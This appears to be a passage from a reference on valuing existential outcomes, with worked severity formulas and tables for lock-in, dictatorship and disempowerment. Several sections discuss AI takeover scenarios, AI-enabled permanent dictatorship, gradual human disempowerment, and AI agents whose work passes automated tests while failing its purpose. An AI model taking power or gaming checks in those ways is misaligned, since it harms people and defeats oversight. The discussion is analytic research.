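[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

For the example this is 4 × 9 = 36. Forethought considers a range of other values:

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
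|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

(Forethought's own table is for a 1 percent reduction in each problem. In the last row it prints the full gains by mistake, which are 100 times too large, but the ratio is correct.)

These gains from guaranteeing survival assume that the worlds a rescue would save are as good, on average, as the worlds that survive anyway. Forethought gives a case in which they are much worse. The world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and F at 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and F at 1 percent. The averages are still 20 and 10 percent, but a world that needs rescuing is 95 percent likely to be badly run, so the future saved is worth, on average, only 1.9 percent of the best. Guaranteeing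 survival then gains 0.0038 instead of 0.02, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, and working on a large problem may still be a poor use of money. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. It concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority, and says its argument is most likely to fail on tractability.

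### Why a pleasant lock-in comes close to extinction

In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) and his co-author Fin Moorhouse defend an F of around 0.1 for a world that has avoided disaster, though that may seem very low. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Being locked into this world forever would be an enormous gain over life today.

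If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, the common-sense utopia forgoes nearly all the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within humanity's possible reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of that value. For illustration, they value the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on such a view, which is a severity of 0.9999, compared with 1 for extinction.

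Nearly all of that loss consists of people who never come to exist, so counting it depends on accepting the total view or something close to it. On a person-affecting view, the missing people are no loss, and the inhabitants of the utopia have little ground for complaint.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a large civilisation could waste most of its potential without noticing. It might mistreat digital minds, or fill the galaxies with blissful beings when knowledge and friendship matter too. In their simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but the one low score reduces their product to 0.02. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

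The model's low expected value depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If good institutions improved all five factors together, so that they always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. That is more than five times the value under independence, but still far below the ceiling.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future as the probability *p* at which it is as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. This is the standard gamble from the health surveys, with the best feasible future in place of full health and extinction in place of death. A severity of 0.9999 means that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is no better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of the best feasible future and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of extinction. They add that ranking outcomes this way doesn't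 commit anyone to taking the gamble, since it may be wrong to impose such risks on other people.

Forethought counts a future as non-survival if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, or 0.001 on this scale. By this definition, a common-sense utopia valued at 0.0001 would count as non-survival, and locking it in would be an existential catastrophe. However, an AI takeover that left a future worth 0.01 would count as survival.

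### The unknown ceiling

MacAskill accepts that nobody knows how good the best future could be, and thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what it would look like. In the series, he and Moorhouse set the upper limit at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than anyone is now.

A mistake about the value of the best feasible future changes the estimated severity of every lesser outcome. If the best feasible future is ten times as good as MacAskill supposes and everything else stays the same, F drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and the ratio rises from 36 to 396. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If value is proportional to resources, that discovery greatly increased the estimated loss in every future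 confined to one galaxy, even though life in those futures would be no worse than previously thought.

MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably include low existential risk and many surviving moral viewpoints. This is sensible advice for people who can't describe the best possible future, but it doesn't give modellers a numerical value for that future.

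A better reply follows from the formula for the ratio, which is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. For someone who puts the chance of survival at 80 percent, flourishing is the larger problem as long as they expect the average surviving future to be less than 80 percent as good as the best one. That conclusion can be justified despite great uncertainty about the ceiling, but claims that the problem is 36 or 9,801 times larger can't be.

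### Bounded value

Value may also stop growing as a civilisation expands. If value has an upper limit, a happy society in one solar system could already be near it. On views of this kind, Moorhouse and MacAskill value the common-sense utopia at 0.8, which makes its severity 0.2 instead of 0.9999.

They reply that most views with an upper limit are still hard to satisfy:

- If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter. Value is then nearly proportional to resources after all.
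- If it applies only to what humanity adds, a view can put good and bad things through separate curves and add the results. A civilisation across 10²² stars that devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would then contain a whole star system of them, enough to lose more than half of the achievable value.
- A view can instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This one is easy to satisfy, but it allows a tiny change to tip the scale. A million galaxies of misery could exactly cancel out many more of happiness, and adding one small utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

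Proportional views have problems too. On these views, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this can seem fanatical. Readers who find this ranking harder to believe than the tipping problem have little reason to accept a severity of 0.9999.

A modeller with equal confidence in one proportional view and two bounded ones could average them. The common-sense utopia is then worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.533, which gives a severity of 0.47. This assumes the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call an arbitrary choice. They think the more plausible comparisons make the gap larger on the proportional view. If it is 100 times as large there, the severity rises to 0.98.

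### One outcome against several baselines

The choice of baseline matters even when everyone agrees on what a lock-in would be like. Suppose a permanent regime leaves the population at its present size and gives each person 0.9 of today's welfare. The severity is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when measured against today, but 1 − 0.9/900 = 0.999 when measured against a future 900 times better.

| Baseline | Severity at 0.1 of today's welfare | At 0.9 of today's welfare | At 10 times today's welfare |
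|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.9 | 0.1 | −9 (a gain) |
| 10 times better than today | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 900 times better than today | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

In the bottom row, a brutal regime, a slightly worse version of the present and a golden age all look about as bad as extinction, so this baseline is almost useless for comparing dictatorships.

Changing the baseline changes the ratio between the two losses but not the absolute difference. In the earlier example of 8 billion people over 100 years, extinction loses 800 billion against today's baseline and the regime at 0.9 loses 80 billion, so extinction is ten times as bad. Against the better future, extinction loses 720 trillion and the regime loses about 719.3 trillion, so extinction is only 0.1 percent worse. The regime is 720 billion better than extinction in both cases.

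Those proportions still affect decisions. A donor who could avert a 1 percent chance of either outcome would pay ten times as much to prevent extinction if humanity would otherwise continue as it is today, but about the same for both if it would otherwise reach the far better future. The donor therefore needs to know what would probably happen otherwise, and the best feasible future is a poor guide to that. With F at 0.1, a lock-in worth 0.05 has a severity of 0.95 against the best future, but it removes only half of what a surviving humanity could expect. The loss formula at the start of this reference uses the future people would otherwise have had, so the appropriate weight is 0.5.

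Mixing baselines causes a larger error. A modeller who multiplied the severity of 0.999 by today's 800 billion person-years would report a loss of 799 billion for a regime that makes people's lives a tenth worse than they are now.

### When the successors are not human

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He allows that the loss would be smaller if the AI systems that take over create something valuable, which would weaken the premise. He still gives it a 95 percent probability, conditional on the first five premises.

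Greaves says that replacing humanity entirely with an AI that has no feelings need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI then created large numbers of beings with high welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly define extinction as the end of the human population without a morally valuable successor.

Successors could also arise without AI. Forethought thinks that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. If the chance were 50 percent and that civilisation could be expected to do as well as humanity, human extinction would destroy only half the future's expected value. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals could therefore destroy less expected value than a takeover by a worthless AI that spread through the galaxy and left no room for anyone else.

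Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the moral status of successors into a number. Their main subject is an economy where AI agents do more work than people can check. Some of the unchecked work passes every automated test but fails to do what people wanted, and it uses up resources that humans could have consumed. They call this volume of failed work X and define total welfare as

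W = ∫ e^(−rt) × [U(C) + λ × V(X)] dt

C is human consumption, U is the utility people get from it, V is the utility of the agents' activity and *r* is the discount rate. λ (lambda) ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, AI is only a tool and the resources it diverts are wasted. At 1, AI systems are humanity's descendants and the diverted resources are their inheritance. On the second view, if V were high enough, human consumption could fall to zero without making the outcome worse.

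The parameter feeds directly into a severity weight. Suppose human utility is 100 a year without a takeover and 20 a year with one, and the AI systems' utility after the takeover is 60. The severity is

s = 1 − (20 + 60 × λ) / 100 = 0.8 − 0.6 × λ

The loss falls from 0.8 at λ = 0 to 0.2 at λ = 1. If the AI systems' utility were 200 instead of 60, the loss would be zero at λ = 0.4, and the takeover would be an improvement at higher values of λ.

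An explicit λ lets readers insert their own view, but the formula's other term, V, is hard to interpret. It depends on the resources that agents use up, and Catalini and colleagues don't require that the agents feel anything. Their examples of X include software with a hidden security flaw and a tutoring program that gives pupils the answers. These failures don't clearly add to anyone's welfare. Greaves's condition, that the successors have high welfare, is a better test.

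λ also combines a question of fact, whether AI systems have welfare, with a moral question about how much that welfare should count. A modeller can separate them. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that the systems have welfare, and would count it fully if they do, can set λ to 0.2 and get an expected severity of 0.68. No possible world in this example has that severity, though. It is 0.2 if the systems have welfare and 0.8 if they don't.

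## Permanent dictatorship: unequal losses and lives worse than death

A permanent world dictatorship is hard to represent under either convention because it would affect people so differently. The rulers may be better off than they would have been in a free world, most subjects would be worse off, and some prisoners might be better off dead. A single severity weight doesn't show these differences, and a population share can't express the prisoners' loss at all.

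### Caplan on why dictatorships end

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian regime could last. He defines totalitarianism as government that tries to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy. He estimates that such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and thinks they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power.

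None of the main regimes stayed totalitarian for very long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than 13 years, while the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan attributes the change in the two communist regimes to succession. New leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan rejects the explanation that the communist systems were unworkable, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

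The leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without being conquered. Caplan adds that brain scans or genetic tests could screen hidden sceptics out of the ruling party, and that life extension could keep one leader in power indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance of the public would matter less, because the danger to past totalitarian regimes came from doubters near the top.

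He gives these probabilities that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

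Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork. They imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at about 20 percent or less, since a higher chance would push the overall figure above 5 percent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem below the most urgent ones because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, starting with gaining control of a large part of the world.

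Caplan also warns against playing down totalitarianism just because humanity would probably survive it. Even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, 75 percent of people were still alive after three years, so counting only deaths would put the loss at 25 percent. He suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He supports this with a passage from George Orwell's novel *1984*, which conveys the horror but doesn't provide a severity weight.

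### AI and the problem of succession

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence could remove the weakness Caplan identified. A regime could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct any errors, so the goals wouldn't drift as they do between human generations. AI systems that shared those goals could run the army, the police and the economy. They wouldn't age, and if one changed, the regime could restore it from a saved copy. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such a regime could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless something from outside stopped it.

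The claim is that a permanent dictatorship would be technically possible, not that it is likely. The regime would need enough power to defeat every rival and AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers intended.

### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord classifies unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Caplan's regime is an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on everyone else. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord describes "a world in chains" where a global totalitarian regime has enslaved people.

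A reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum gives examples of dystopias that nobody wants and dystopias that most people want. In an undesired one, from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop. The article's example of a desired dystopia, from Bostrom, is a society that hands over its activities to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. These minds might insist that their lives are going well, but on many theories there would be no one left with any welfare to count.

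The electric-shock world needs only one severity weight because everyone suffers in the same way. The unconscious world has a severity of 1, even though its inhabitants would answer a survey very positively. An enforced dystopia needs a separate weight for each group.

### Adding up losses by group

Suppose everyone would have a welfare of 1 in a free world. Under a dictatorship, 1 percent of people would rule, 69 percent would be ruled but not persecuted, and 30 percent would be persecuted. The persecuted would have a welfare of −0.5, close to the value of the worst health state in the UK value set (−0.567).

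| Group | Share of people | Welfare | Severity | Share × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 1% | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Ordinary subjects | 69% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.276 |
| Persecuted | 30% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.450 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.279 | 0.721 | 0.721 |

Average welfare is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.30 × (−0.5) = 0.279, so the average severity is 1 − 0.279, or about 0.72. Multiplying each group's severity (how much its members lose) by its share of the population and adding the results gives the same number.

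A modeller who uses only the share of people affected can greatly misestimate the welfare lost, even if that share is accurate. In the earlier example of 8 billion people over 100 years, the regime's true loss is 577 billion person-years. Counting everyone harmed as wholly lost gives 99 percent, or 792 billion. Counting only people whose lives aren't worth living gives 30 percent, or 240 billion.

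The table also shows that the persecuted are less than a third of the population but bear 62 percent of the net loss, which a single weight of 0.72 would not show. If the dictatorship stayed in place but treated them like its other subjects, the average severity would fall from 0.72 to 0.39.

People killed in the takeover can be another group, with a severity of 1. If the takeover killed 10 percent of people, the population stayed 10 percent smaller, and the survivors were divided among the other groups in the same proportions as before, the loss would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.721 = 0.749.

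If the regime killed the persecuted instead of keeping them alive in misery, the severity of their loss would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the total loss from 0.72 to 0.57. Capping severity at 1 gives 0.57 in both cases, because it counts a life of torture as equal to death. The arithmetic doesn't justify killing the prisoners, because it leaves out their rights, their wish to live and any chance of release.

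Duration matters as much as severity. Caplan's 5 percent estimate is for a regime that lasts at least 1,000 years, which may still be temporary. If humanity would otherwise have a stable population for a million years, a dictatorship like this one destroys 0.07 percent of baseline welfare if it falls after 1,000 years and humanity fully recovers. If AI lets it last the whole million years, it destroys 72 percent. A 5 percent chance of such a permanent regime is then as bad as a 3.6 percent chance of extinction at the same date.

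### Priority to the worst off

A simple sum counts a small improvement in a prisoner's life the same as an equal improvement in a ruler's. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. A modeller can include this by converting each person's welfare, *w*, before averaging:

g(w) = (1 − e^(−κw)) / κ

This is the exponential curve that Bostrom tested for lifetime QALYs, and it also works for negative welfare. Higher values of κ give more priority to the worst off. Severity is 1 minus the ratio of the average g(w) under the regime to g(1), the value of a normal life.

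| Rule | Value of a small gain to a persecuted person, relative to an ordinary subject | Severity of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 1 | 0.72 |
| κ = 1 | 3 | 0.80 |
| κ = 2 | 9 | 1.03 |

With strong priority, the regime becomes slightly worse than extinction, although nobody's life has changed.

The result also depends on whether priority goes to people having bad years or people with bad lives. Suppose the regime spread the same years of persecution evenly over everyone outside the ruling group. Each subject's lifetime average would then be about 0.27, so nobody's life as a whole would be worse than not living. The simple sum would stay at 0.72. Applying κ = 1 to lifetime averages would give 0.62, compared with 0.80 when a fixed group is persecuted for life.

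### When lock-in is worse than extinction

Extinction leaves a total welfare of zero, so a lock-in is worse than extinction when its own total is below zero. The example regime would reach that point if any one of these changed:

| What changes | In the example | Where total welfare reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people persecuted, with fewer ordinary subjects | 30% | 55% |
| Welfare of the persecuted | −0.5 | −1.43 |
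| Welfare of ordinary subjects | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Weight on welfare below zero | 1 | 2.9 |

If average welfare under a permanent dictatorship is below zero, a longer regime does more harm, and protecting it from asteroids or pandemics makes the outcome worse. When a lock-in is added to Thorstad's Simple Model, this harm can quickly outweigh the value of the free era. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe per century, the free era is worth as much as four centuries of free life. In the same units, each century of a lock-in with a severity of 1.2 is worth −0.2, so with a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the whole lock-in is worth −0.2/0.01 = −20.

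If half of all catastrophes are lock-ins like this and half are extinctions, the whole future is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−20) = −6. Preventing an extinction this century gains the value of the century (1) but exposes humanity to that future (−6), for a net loss of 5. In this model, preventing extinction is worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter of catastrophes are such lock-ins. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls, so humanity eventually suffers one fate or the other. If people could make the free world permanently safe, survival would be worth much more.

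Writers on suffering risks, or s-risks, are mainly concerned with futures containing lives worse than death. Althaus and Gloor (2016), in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define these risks as events that would cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. They argue that people who care most about suffering should prioritize preventing the worst futures over ensuring that humanity has a future at all. According to the Forum's article on dystopia, a world without consciousness would be catastrophic on many moral theories but may not be on suffering-focused ones.

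The best-known objection comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who pointed out in 1958 that if only the reduction of suffering mattered, a ruler able to destroy humanity painlessly would have a duty to do so. This objection is powerful against a view that gives happiness no weight, but less so against one that counts happiness and gives suffering extra weight. In the dictatorship example, counting each unit of welfare below zero as 2.9 units would be enough.

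Other critics doubt that very bad futures are likely. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people often create good things for their own sake but rarely bad things, so he thinks the hope of the best futures outweighs the fear of the worst. A dictator may be an exception. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about sadistic or psychopathic people gaining power. Caplan claims that most totalitarian brutality was unnecessary for keeping power, which suggests that self-interest wouldn't restrain such a ruler. However, he also imagines a regime that needs less violence because it uses drugs or genetic engineering to make people docile. How bad life under that regime would be depends on whether welfare means more than contentment.

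### Gradual disempowerment

People can also lose control without a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Payments for labour equal about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour.

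Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe, but they don't estimate how much welfare it would destroy. They describe two versions, and the loss of welfare would differ greatly between them. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy and may live no worse than now, but nearly all economic activity serves AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet even basic needs.

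If everyone is disempowered but keeps a welfare of 1, severity is 0 compared with life today, whereas it is 0.8 if everyone falls to 0.2. A count of disempowered people would give 100 percent in both cases. The severity of 0 would be higher against a baseline in which life would have improved. Kulveit and colleagues still regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose.

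Comfort might also be fragile in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's worst regimes depended on people, and that this dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. AI could end this dependence. If a comfortable population faced a 10 percent chance of soon falling under the dictatorship in the example, the expected severity would be about 0.07 instead of 0.

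*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. If progress stalled, people might have time to regain control, which would make the loss temporary.

### Surveys of freedom and life satisfaction

The welfare value of 0.6 for ordinary subjects is invented, and surveys could in principle provide a better one. Caplan says in a footnote that many authoritarian regimes, which he distinguishes from totalitarian ones, provide reasonable levels of prosperity and happiness, but he cites no data.

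Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can call referendums and propose laws. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, analysed interviews with more than 6,000 residents and scored each canton from 1 to 6 for direct democracy. Each extra point was associated with a 2.8 percentage point increase in the share of people who gave their life satisfaction the highest score, after adjustment for income, employment and other personal characteristics. The link was weaker among foreign residents, who can't vote, which suggests that people value taking part as well as the policies that result.

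*Direct democracy and life satisfaction revisited* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) casts doubt on that finding. It found no robust relationship in newer Swiss data after allowing for cultural differences between cantons. In any case, a canton with fewer referendums is still a democracy, so the Swiss data are weak evidence about life under a dictatorship.

Comparisons between countries cover a wider range of regimes. *Social Environments for World Happiness* (Helliwell, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses polls from about 150 countries in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The polls also ask people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. Other things equal, a country where everyone is satisfied with that freedom has an average rating about 1.2 points higher than one where nobody is.

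To turn 1.2 points into a severity weight, a modeller must decide which rating is as bad as not living (the zero level). For people who would otherwise rate their lives at 6, the severity is 0.2 if the zero level is 0, 0.3 if it is 2, and 1.2 if it is 5. Modellers can't tell from the poll which zero level is right. The poll's freedom question is about personal freedom, which people without political rights may still feel they have. Cheerful people may also give higher answers to both the freedom question and the life rating question.

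Helliwell and colleagues hold income constant, so their estimate omits any harm a dictatorship does by making people poorer. If they left income out of the analysis, the estimate would include harm from poverty that dictatorship didn't cause. People may also adapt to a loss of freedom, which could hide the harm it does, and the health surveys have the same problem.

Fear can distort answers too. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) describes an online survey in China that let people hide their individual opinions. Respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some lists included an extra statement supporting the regime, so the difference between the average counts gave the share of people who agreed with it. Stated support was about 25 percentage points higher when the researchers asked directly. That result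 concerns political support, so a modeller can't simply subtract 25 points from reported life satisfaction.

Surveys may miss the people who suffer most. If a survey of the example dictatorship reached the rulers and ordinary subjects but none of the persecuted, and everyone answered honestly, average welfare would appear to be 0.61 instead of 0.28. The estimated severity would be 0.39, just over half the true figure of 0.72.
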